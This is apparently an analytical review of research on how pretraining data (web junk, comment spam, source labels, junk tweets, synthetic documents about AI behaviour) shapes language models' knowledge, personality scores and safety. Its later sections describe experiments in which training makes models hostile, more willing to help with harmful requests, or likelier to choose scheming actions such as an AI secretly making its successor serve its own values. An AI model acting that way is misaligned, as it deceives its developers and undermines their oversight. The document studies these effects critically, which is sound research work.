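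Next, Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 repetitions, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 it disappeared. Nothing in the training data explained the token, so the models had to learn from experience that the text after it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting Wikipedia's address at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, and their abstract describes the result in terms of domain names, but the experiment used no real websites or addresses.

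The kind of junk also matters. Junk biographies did no harm when they covered only 1,000 people and kept recurring in different wordings. Menus and standard footers are closer to this repetitive junk, while comment spam with new details on every page is closer to the junk biographies of 100 million people.

The factor of 20 probably overstates how much web junk harms a model's knowledge. The junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones, so without the token a model could not distinguish them until it reached the person's name, and perhaps not even then. Web spam often differs in wording and layout from the article above it, which gives the model some of the information that the token supplied.

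Models can still fail to learn facts from a source that is easy to tell apart from the rest of the training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with real web pages, which look nothing like them. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% or less of the training text, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At 20%, a model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

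Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Until the biographies are common enough in the training data, a small model reduces its total loss most by storing the web text instead. Larger models could learn the biographies when they made up a smaller share of the data. So junk in the training data can reduce how much a small model learns, even if the model never produces junk in its answers.

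### Web addresses in real training data

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left out the domain names so that the model would also work without them. They named the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

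They trained four sizes of model on the DCLM corpus and tested them on ten sets of questions, without giving an address.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average score, ordinary training | Average score, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

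An ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo reached the same score with a third less data. Each result comes from one run. Gao and colleagues estimate that chance moves the average by only about 0.1, but they repeated just the last tenth of training, which probably understates the variation. The gains on two other corpora were similar, at 1.1 points on C4 and 0.8 on RefinedWeb, so the effect is probably real.

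The cooldown was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout scored only 50.3 when tested without one, well below the ordinary model.

#### Starting with a reputable address

Gao and colleagues had the 1.6-billion-parameter models write 4,096 short texts with no prompt, then the same number after Wikipedia's web address, and used a classifier to score each text for toxicity. The address lowered the average score for both the ordinary model and the MeCo model, but the MeCo model's fell further. They describe that drop as several-fold compared with an ordinary model given no address. The ordinary model presumably responded because web pages often mention Wikipedia's address near text from it or about it.

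This is good evidence that a model can keep the tones of different sources separate. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because the models were not answering questions. Part of the drop may also come from a change of subject, since encyclopedia topics, such as rivers, give little occasion for rudeness.

Web addresses affected ability too. On one set of common-sense questions, a MeCo model got 54.7% right without an address, 60.9% after the address of Fact Monster (a trivia site), and 53.6% after 4chan's. The team did not measure how rude the model became after 4chan's address, so the results don't show whether it had learned to link that tone with the address. They also did not study post-training.

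### Which labels help

MeCo still averaged 56.7 when a random string replaced each domain name. Grouping pages from the same site therefore seems to matter more than what the label means. Giving addresses only for the most common 0.2% of sites, and "unknown" for all others, lowered the average slightly to 56.4, so the labels for less common sites also helped.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb selected for educational value. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

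| Label before each document | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score in three grades | 46.6% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| One of WebOrganizer's 576 pairs of topic and format | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in a model's own words | 47.3% |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 47.1% |

Only the more detailed labels helped. With full web addresses or detailed quality scores, a model needed about 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Using both brought no further gain by the end of training. Putting the label after the document, so that the model had to predict it, saved about 20% of the tokens at best.

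WebOrganizer's labels made no difference to ability, although they include "Comment Section" and "Spam / Ads". They might still help control tone. Fan and colleagues cite their group's earlier finding that topic and format labels steered a model's output better than domain names did.

The five new tokens are the most relevant to unlabelled corpora, because they were identical on every document and so carried no information about it. The trained model still used them differently depending on the quality of the text that followed. For example, it used the fourth token much less on high-quality documents. So a model can infer something about quality from the text alone. But FineWeb-Edu is a narrow test of this, because its filter had already removed every page with a low educational score, and most spam with them.

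Fan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article, using only a model's internal representation of the text. The classifiers were least accurate with the model trained without labels and most accurate with those trained with page addresses or detailed topics as labels. Labels apparently help a model represent differences in writing style, which should make it easier to keep a spammer's style out of other text.

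Training with source labels can also hurt performance when a prompt has no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial grammars in which models trained with labels were worse at inferring the source from a short prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer. This could matter in practice because people often ask assistants short questions, though a cooldown like MeCo's may reduce the problem.

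### Labels and unwanted habits

Benchmark gains are only indirect evidence about dispositions. A fine-tuning experiment with two languages tests more directly whether a labelled habit appears when the label is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions, half with answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The team repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. Without that instruction, the new model reliably answered in French, so only the unlabelled habit had spread to unrelated requests.

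In this case the label had to describe the habit. In another experiment, the team trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which tends to make a model hostile in unrelated conversations. A label that mentioned the flaws or called the model malicious greatly reduced the hostility, but a meaningless string did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a fitting label makes the text less surprising, so training on it causes less change to the model as a whole.

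This can be reconciled with MeCo's finding that random strings worked as well as real addresses. Pretraining is long enough for a model to learn what kind of text follows each string, and Gao's team tested the random strings only on ability. Tan and colleagues also found that a label based on an invented association worked only after the model had learned the association.

Labels can also apply to parts of a page. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using preference scores during pretraining. The best method trained the model to predict text given its score, so that users could later ask for high-scoring text. It reduced unwanted output more than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective fine-tuning did, without lowering the model's ability. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes adding a warning tag at random points,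 only in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag.

### Comments under a labelled article

Few corpora include source labels in the training text. Most keep each page's address in a separate field, which ordinary training ignores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one exception, an open model whose pretraining documents each began with their content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping this kind of information in news text, and recommends that developers stop removing it.

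Even a full address would not separate the *Courier*'s article from the comments below it, because all thirty-five lines would have the same label. The model would have to find the boundary from clues in the text, such as a commenter's name on a line of its own. The original HTML often marks the comment section, but an extractor normally discards that markup. It could instead leave a short marker where the comments begin, with almost no extra work.

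How much labelling matters probably depends on the kind of leftover text. A menu or a "You may also like" list has an obvious form and place, and nothing in a user's question resembles it, so models should learn to keep it where it belongs without a label. Spam comments like the one about the grandfather who fished under Mill Bridge are harder to contain, because most of their text reads like ordinary conversation. From enough of these, a model could learn that friendly conversation sometimes ends by promoting a product. Spam written as an answer to someone's question is even closer to what an assistant does.

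In post-training, developers label each conversation with special markers that hardly ever occur on web pages. These should help a model tell a chat from a comment section, although whether traits from pretraining survive post-training is a separate question. To test a similar marker for comments, developers could train two models on identical pages, one with the marker and one without, and then give both the same post-training. If the model without the marker recommended more products when people asked for advice, some of the sales talk in the comments must have carried over into its conversations.

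## Junk tweets, specialist texts and personality questionnaires

Few developers label their sources, so most models are trained on each kind of text without labels. Two research groups have used personality questionnaires to test how this affects a model's character. Both used continued pretraining, in which a finished model is trained further to predict the next token on a chosen set of texts. One group used tweets, some of which resemble comment spam, and the other used specialist collections such as court opinions and medical papers. Neither used leftover boilerplate or comments from web pages.

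### Two definitions of a junk tweet

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from slang for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people. The team used a public collection of a million tweets and defined junk in two ways.

Under the first definition, junk tweets have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control tweets have more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. For the second definition, GPT-4o mini sorted tweets into junk and high quality. Its prompt listed conspiracy theories, clickbait, promotional content and spam-like repetition as junk, so this definition is closer to comment spam, but the labels are rough. Three people checked a sample in which half of the tweets were labelled high quality, and they agreed with the model 76% of the time. Guessing would have given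 50%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.52, compared with 0.73 in the FinerWeb study.

The collection had only 1.22 million tokens of long, ignored tweets, so the team cut every training set to about that size. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all already trained as assistants. They trained each model on its tweets three times, then on 5,000 example instructions to briefly repeat post-training. For comparison, they trained the original models on the same 5,000 examples but no tweets.

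Xing and colleagues wanted control models because even harmless extra training can change an assistant a great deal, for instance by making it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If they had compared the junk models only with the originals, they would have blamed the junk for those changes too.

The paper has changed since October 2025. The first version dated the tweets to 2010, while the current one dates them to 2021–2023 and uses stricter criteria for the control tweets. The results below are from the current version unless otherwise stated.

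### Llama 3's personality scores

To measure personality, the team used TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Seungbeen Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024; not the Lee of the deduplication study). The test covers the Big Five, the traits that personality researchers use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It also covers three "dark" traits: psychopathy (low empathy and thrill-seeking), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation).

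Lee and colleagues took statements from personality questionnaires for people, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable", and had GPT-4 turn them into specific situations. In one, someone who walks to clear their mind finds the walks less peaceful with friends along and asks what to do. Two of the four answers suit an extravert (keep the walks social, or invite a friend to a mindfulness class) and two suit an introvert (walk alone, or take up a quiet hobby). A score of 75 means the model chose answers that are high in the trait, such as the extravert's answers here, about three-quarters of the time. Choosing at random would give about 50.

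| Llama 3 8B after training on | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 2.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 75.6 |
| Long, ignored tweets (control) | 39.7 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 75.3 |
| 20% short, popular tweets | 39.3 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 75.0 |
| 50% short, popular tweets | 29.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 68.0 |
| 80% short, popular tweets | 74.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 66.8 |
| 100% short, popular tweets | 75.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
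| High-quality tweets (control) | 25.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 70.6 |
| 20% low-quality tweets | 27.3 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 71.6 |
| 50% low-quality tweets | 23.5 | 16.9 | 20.2 | 69.9 |
| 80% low-quality tweets | 9.3 | 17.4 | 22.7 | 74.2 |
| 100% low-quality tweets | 46.1 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 82.0 |

In the study, training on junk tweets raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7, but training on the control tweets produced about half that rise. The control tweets lowered the narcissism score by 11.6 points, so the model trained on short, popular tweets scored 25.1 points above its control but only 13.5 above the original model. The junk tweets lowered agreeableness by 11 points, while the control tweets left it almost unchanged.

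The choice of control tweets also matters. In the paper's first version, the control model scored 33.5 for psychopathy and 18.9 for narcissism, while the junk model's scores were the same as in the current version.

The first 20% of junk made no difference to psychopathy scores, the model with 50% scored ten points below the control, and almost all of the increase came between 50% and 80%. A steady effect would have added about 7 points for each additional 20% of junk. Narcissism rose most between 80% and 100%. The table appears to show one training run per mix, so we can't tell whether there is a real threshold or whether the scores vary a lot by chance.

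The low-quality tweets had a less consistent effect. The model trained only on junk tweets scored 20.3 points higher on psychopathy than the control, which was trained on none, but the model trained on 80% junk had the lowest psychopathy score of any model trained on tweets. The all-junk model also scored slightly lower than the control on narcissism and 11.4 points higher on agreeableness. Training on promotional and sensational tweets apparently made it choose more callous answers to some questions and more accommodating answers to others.

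Confusion alone is a poor explanation for these scores, although a model that often picked answers at random would also drift toward 50. To go from 2.2 to 39.7 on psychopathy by guessing, the first control model would have had to guess on 78% of the questions. Guessing that often on the conscientiousness questions would have lowered its score there from 89.2 to about 58, but it scored 89.5.

A better explanation may be that the extra training undid some of Llama's post-training. Lee and colleagues found that post-training lowers the dark traits and raises agreeableness and conscientiousness. If training on almost any tweets weakens that effect, the model could score higher on psychopathy without having learned its new answers from the tweets. In that case, the result may also not apply to pretraining from scratch, where there is no post-training to undo.

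### Smaller effects in the Qwen models

The paper's appendix gives scores for the other three models. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored after training on short, popular tweets than after training on long, ignored ones.

| Model | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +36.0 | +25.1 | +9.3 | −11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −3.1 | −5.8 | −3.6 |
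| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +2.5 | +7.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.3 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +4.3 |

Psychopathy hardly changed in any Qwen model, and the other traits moved in both directions. To summarise all four models, Xing and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which compares the average difference with the spread of scores between models:

*g* = *J* × (junk average − control average) / *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and *J* corrects for small groups (it is 0.87 for two groups of four). They treat a *g* above 0.3 as non-trivial. For the published psychopathy scores, *g* is 0.87 × 9.9 / 28.4, or about 0.30, which only just reaches their threshold. Llama accounts for nine-tenths of the average difference.

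The Qwen3 4B results are another reason to be careful with the test. The original model scored 53.1 for conscientiousness and 55.9 for agreeableness, both close to what random answers would give. After training on the control tweets, it scored 89.9 and 74.9. The original model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, probably often failed to answer in the format the test expected. That is a more likely explanation than a million tokens of ignored tweets making it so much more conscientious.

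When the junk data was low-quality tweets, the kind that most resembles comment spam, the models did not consistently show darker traits. Psychopathy changed by less than one point in every Qwen model. The most consistent change was in agreeableness, which rose in all four models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points.

### Length, popularity and anger

The first definition of junk combines length with popularity. To separate their effects, Xing and colleagues trained more Llama models on tweets chosen by only one of these criteria. Either one alone made the models worse at answering science questions and working with long documents, and more willing to help with harmful requests. Xing and colleagues did not report personality scores for these models, so we don't know whether length or popularity raised Llama's psychopathy score.

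Classifiers also scored both kinds of junk tweets higher than the controls for toxicity, insults and anger. The low-quality tweets had an average toxicity of 0.054, compared with 0.017 for the high-quality ones. Hostile wording might be enough to raise the dark traits, because models trained on more toxic text in the filtering experiments also wrote more toxic text. Xing and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but have not tested it.

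The researchers also trained Llama on an equal amount of text from C4 and on a random sample of tweets. The paper reports only these models' ability and safety, so it doesn't show how much of the personality change also occurs with ordinary web text. Ordinary web text can, however, make a finished assistant less safe. On a set of harmful requests, training on C4 raised Llama's risk score from 61.4 to 75.2, while training on the long, ignored tweets raised it to 68.0.

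The evidence about the style of Llama's answers is better. Xing and colleagues asked it 1,172 science questions and told it to think step by step. After training on short tweets of any popularity, it got 65.7% right, and about 120 of its 402 wrong answers contained no reasoning. After training on short, popular tweets, it got 57.3% right, and about 375 of its 501 wrong answers contained no reasoning. Both sets of tweets were short, so length can't be the only cause of the missing reasoning, though short training texts may well teach a model to be terse.

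#### Attempts at repair

The team tried to reverse the damage in the Llama model trained entirely on short, popular tweets. They raised the number of example instructions from 5,000 to 50,000, and separately continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control tweets. The extra instructions helped most, but the best repaired models still scored 17.3 percentage points below the original on science questions and 9 points below it on long documents, and their risk score for harmful requests was 17.4 points worse. These tests did not include personality, so they don't show whether the high psychopathy score would have lasted.

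The damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. When the learning rate was one-tenth as large, the gap between the junk and control models on long documents shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The 1.22 million tokens of tweets all came at the end of training, and each tweet appeared three times. The same text scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data would probably have much less influence.

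Nobody seems to have repeated the personality experiment. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the design to test a method for choosing training data, with 50,000 samples, 90% of them junk. Its tests cover text prediction, long documents and science questions, so it gives no independent evidence about personality.

### Eleven mixtures of specialist text

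The second study used much more text and no tweets. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures from the Pile, each with about 68.6 million tokens, and named each mixture after a character. The "Legal Analyst" mixture contained court opinions. The "Business Advisor" mixture, the closest to reader comments, contained company emails and text from two discussion sites, Stack Exchange and Hacker News.

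The models had no post-training, and each answered a Big Five questionnaire of about a thousand items on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

| Trait | Before extra training | Lowest of the 11 | Highest of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (Legal Analyst) | 3.27 (Health Advisor) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (Cultural Scholar) | 3.46 (Health Advisor) |
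| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two models) | 3.16 (two models) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (Legal Analyst) | 3.14 (Scientific Mathematician) |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (Literary Classicist) | 3.15 (Health Advisor) |

All of these averages are close to 3, the midpoint. A program that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the models' ranged from 1.07 to 1.58. A model that answered 4 to everything on a balanced questionnaire would also average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the Legal Analyst's. So these scores may reflect very little personality.

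With about 200 items per trait, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so a change would have to be nearly 0.3 to stand out from chance. About a quarter of the 55 changes from the original model are that large, and most of those are falls in extraversion or neuroticism. Extraversion fell in all 11 models and neuroticism in ten, regardless of the training text. Extra training in general could have caused this, or the original model may have scored a little high on both traits by chance. The study has no control model to distinguish between these explanations. The Business Advisor's agreeableness was 3.08, almost the same as before training, so a large amount of email and forum text did not measurably change that trait.

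#### Are imperatives the cause?

Wang and colleagues go further and claim a "causal link" between features of the text and the traits. They measured five features in a 200,000-token sample of each mixture and predicted how each feature would affect one trait. For instance, they predicted that text with many commands would make a model more assertive and therefore more extraverted. They use these features to explain individual models' traits but do not report how well the predictions hold across all 11 models. The correlations in the table come from their published scores.

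| Feature of the training text | Predicted effect | Correlation across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Higher extraversion | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Higher openness | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Higher conscientiousness | +0.34 |
| Variation in sentiment | Higher neuroticism | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Lower agreeableness | −0.09 |

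With 11 models, a correlation must reach about ±0.60 to be statistically significant, so none of these is significant. Three of the five have the wrong sign, including the one for commands. The Scientific Mathematician's text had by far the most commands (12.1% of sentences), yet the model scored 2.99 on extraversion, below the original model's 3.33.

Wang and colleagues attribute this exception to the friendly "we" of mathematical writing, and other exceptions to combinations of features. They suggest, for example, that long sentences make a model conscientious only if the vocabulary is repetitive. But the Health Advisor had the highest conscientiousness score and the second most varied vocabulary. With five features, five traits and only 11 models, it is easy to find an explanation for each result.

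The word "causal" is partly justified. The team chose each model's training text, so a reliable difference between two models would have to come from the text or from chance in training. But the mixtures differ in subject, period, layout and much else besides the five features, and several share a source, such as Wikipedia or Stack Exchange. To show that commands matter, a researcher could take one mixture, rewrite its commands as statements, and train several models on each version. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that all their results come from a single base model.

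### What a questionnaire measures

Multiple-choice tests are good for finding differences worth investigating, because researchers can put the same questions to every model and score thousands of answers with little effort. But as with other questionnaires, the results can depend on how the questions are posed and may not predict how a model behaves.

TRAIT has fewer problems with form than older tests. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, eight models refused about half of the open questions from questionnaires written for people, but only 3% of TRAIT's. Two psychologists correctly identified which answers were "high" and which "low" in 97.5% of a sample. However, swapping the order of the options still changed 28% of answers about dark traits and 34% of answers about the Big Five, and rewording the question changed 17% and 25%, respectively. Xing and colleagues therefore overstate the test's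 robustness to changes in the prompt, which is part of their case for using it.

Much of this variation should average out over a thousand questions per trait, so it probably doesn't explain Llama's 36-point difference in psychopathy. It matters more for the Qwen models' changes of a few points, especially if the extra training also changed which position in the list a model picks most often.

The models' answers also depend on the situation. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each description of a trait. On more than half of the descriptions of agreeableness, the models answered two scenarios one way and three the other. The overall score therefore averages quite different choices and is a poor guide to what a model will do in any one scenario.

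#### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Several studies have compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* found only a weak connection overall, and the significant links it did find often contradicted the pattern seen in people.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 11 models four tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They ran each model under dozens of combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether its questionnaire answers correlated with its behaviour. In this part of the study, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, which should make consistency easier.

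The models' Big Five scores barely predicted their behaviour. Of 88 correlations, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one was in the expected direction. In people, these traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. If the models had shown correlations of that size, roughly 27 of the 88 should have been significant.

Questions about the behaviour itself worked much better. For example, Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the average correlation was 0.40, similar to results for people. For implicit bias, the correlation was strongly negative (−0.59), meaning that models that stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers.

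Some of that agreement may have occurred because the model's earlier answers were still in its context. When the team put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the connection disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias, which seems to depend more on training than on the prompt. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

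These results don't directly test the way Xing's and Wang's teams used questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under different settings, whereas the training experiments compare models that learned from different text. A large change from training might show up in both answers and behaviour. Still, the results are a strong reason to doubt that a difference of 0.2 on Wang's Big Five scale would be noticeable in conversation. TRAIT's scenarios are closer to real requests, but choosing a callous answer from a list is easier than writing one unprompted.

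#### Answers to harmful requests

Xing's team also collected replies in the models' own words. They gave each model harmful requests that people had written to test an earlier assistant, and GPT-4o scored the replies for risk on a scale up to 100. After training on short, popular tweets, all four models scored higher than their controls, by 7.4 points for Llama and by 6.6, 6.0 and 2.0 for the Qwen models. Training on low-quality tweets raised the score in three of the four. These changes are much smaller than the change in Llama's psychopathy score, but they are more consistent across models, so they are better evidence that the junk affected how the models behave.

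Part of this effect, too, comes from extra training of any kind. Llama's score on these requests was 57.2 originally, 62.8 after C4, 63.4 after the long, ignored tweets and 70.8 after the short, popular ones. The test also measures only willingness to help with something harmful. A model could become more willing to do that without sounding colder or recommending more products when asked for ordinary advice.

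## Whether traits learned in pretraining survive chat training

The junk-tweet experiments trained finished assistants on web text. Developers instead train on web text first and conversations last, so a habit learned from comment sections reaches users only if it survives post-training. The strongest evidence that such influence can last comes from training on text about how AI systems should or do behave. That text bears on an assistant's character much more directly than a menu or an advertisement does.

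### Documents about good and bad AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality documents. To test the models, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions about AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly serve the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model chooses the bad action, so choosing at random would give 50%.

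For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents about an AI in a similar situation. On average, each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. One model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of the good examples and another on 5.5 billion tokens of the bad ones, which made up about 1% of each model's training text. Two more models trained without these documents, and a word filter removed most text about AI from the training data of one of them.

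All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by about 270,000 preference pairs (an appendix table lists 259,922). The results below are for the questions that had matching documents, with a prompt telling the model it is an AI. The "at the end" rows are for extra models that trained on only half a billion tokens of these documents, after all other base training.

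| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good AI behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad AI behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Adding good examples throughout training lowered the base model's score by 35.5 points, and 28.6 points of that gap, about four-fifths, remained after post-training. When the prompt also called the assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless", the scores were 9.3% with the good examples and 33.5% without. The effect extended to 1,503 textbook-based questions for which the team had generated no documents. The scores on those after post-training were 9.6% with the good examples and 38.8% without.

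The bad examples had a less consistent effect. When they were spread throughout training, they raised the base model's score by only 6 points, and after post-training the model scored well below the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, as in the experiment with 4chan posts. When the bad examples were added at the end, they raised the base model's score by 28.8 points, but only 6.5 points of that increase remained after post-training.

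Of these models, the filtered one comes closest to an experiment with naturally occurring text. It scored 13.8 points below the ordinary base model and kept 9.6 points of that advantage after chat training. Some of the difference could come from position bias, which was strongest in the ordinary model. The team presented the options in both orders, so a model that chose by position alone would score 50%. But for most prompts, the models chose the first option 40–60% of the time. Even at 60%, position would decide only about a fifth of the answers, which would raise a score of 31% to about 35%.

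The filter also removed more than discussion of AI. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents by matching words anywhere in the text, so an entire page could be removed because of a recommended headline about a dangerous robot. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that is mostly a plug for a free networking course, followed by a guest's remark about "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species. Each model was trained only once, and the published error bars cover variation between prompts, not between runs.

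### Reflections inserted into web pages

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added moral commentary to ordinary web pages. They gave a language model a constitution, a written set of values, and had it write first-person reflections on what it read. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and often cited articles of the constitution. The team inserted one reflection, preceded by a special token marking the assistant's voice, at a random point in each of 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. The reflections added 0.55% to the training text.

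Half of the annotated text came from pages that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the other half was a random sample of benign pages. The classifier was inaccurate. Another model re-rated 975 pages from the most severe category and classified 61% as benign. The classifier's typical mistakes included flagging search-engine spam and lists of piracy keywords as harmful, so some of the reflections are presumably about spam.

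The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The "token-zero" model had reflections from the start of pretraining, a second model had them only in the last stage, and a third had them in both. Two baselines had no reflections: an ordinary model and a filtered model that did not learn to predict the flagged pages. All five then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations. The model that had produced the reflections wrote the answers in these conversations, using the same constitution.

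The token-zero model and the ordinary one performed similarly at the end of pretraining but differed more after post-training. When asked which of four actions complied with the constitution, they scored 52.1% and 49.3% before post-training, a difference that could easily be chance, and 66.7% and 55.2% afterwards. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, the token-zero model chose the risky action less often than the ordinary model, by 2.8 percentage points before post-training and 18.2 points afterwards. The test prompts changed between the two stages, so only the gaps between models are comparable.

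Minder and colleagues propose an explanation they call persona binding, in which pretraining teaches the model a character with certain values and post-training must then connect that character to the assistant. To test this, they repeated post-training with the same prompts but the original answers from public datasets. The token-zero model then lost its particular advantage on the dilemmas. Using the special token from pretraining in the chat format made little difference, so the effect depended on the content and style of the answers.

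Another experiment shows more directly that some of what the model learned came from pretraining. The team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The token-zero model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. The token-zero model must have learned of these articles in pretraining, although citing an article is easier than acting on it.

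The reported gaps are easy to mix up because they are measured against different models. The table shows the token-zero model's approximate lead in percentage points.

| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Ordinary model | 2 | 18 |
| Moral dilemmas | Reflections only at the end | 4 | 19 |
| Harder constitution questions | Ordinary model | 6 | 18 |
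| Harder constitution questions | Reflections only at the end | 7 | 14 |

Minder and colleagues conclude that starting reflections early matters more as training grows. That may be right, but they compared only two model sizes, and the larger models also had five times as much training text. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones at helping models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Timing also mattered much less in Tice's experiment, where good examples added at the end worked almost as well after post-training as those added throughout. The two teams used different texts and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains their differing results.

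### Trait directions inside a model

Researchers can also study which traits last by looking for them in a model's internal numbers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 copies of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining.

Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the team gave each copy a description of a character called Alex and the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". In one version Alex is malicious, and in the other he is kind. A second model judged the continuations, and the team kept those that were coherent and clearly showed the intended character. They then averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, over each group. The difference between the two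 averages is the persona vector:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

To check that *v* represents the trait, the team used it to steer the model toward the trait, with the same method that the 4chan experiments used to steer away from it. They scaled the steering to the typical size of the model's activations so that they could compare different copies of the model. They counted the vector as working if neutral prompts then led to more malicious text. In the final base model, steering raised the average score for evil from 1.6 to 14.4 out of 100.

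Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed even earlier, but before that point the model couldn't write well enough for the method to find them. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

Trait vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect only for rudeness, probably because its example answers are polite. Preference training weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In a second model, Apertus, most early vectors also worked after post-training, but vectors for evil had almost no effect unless they came from late in pretraining.

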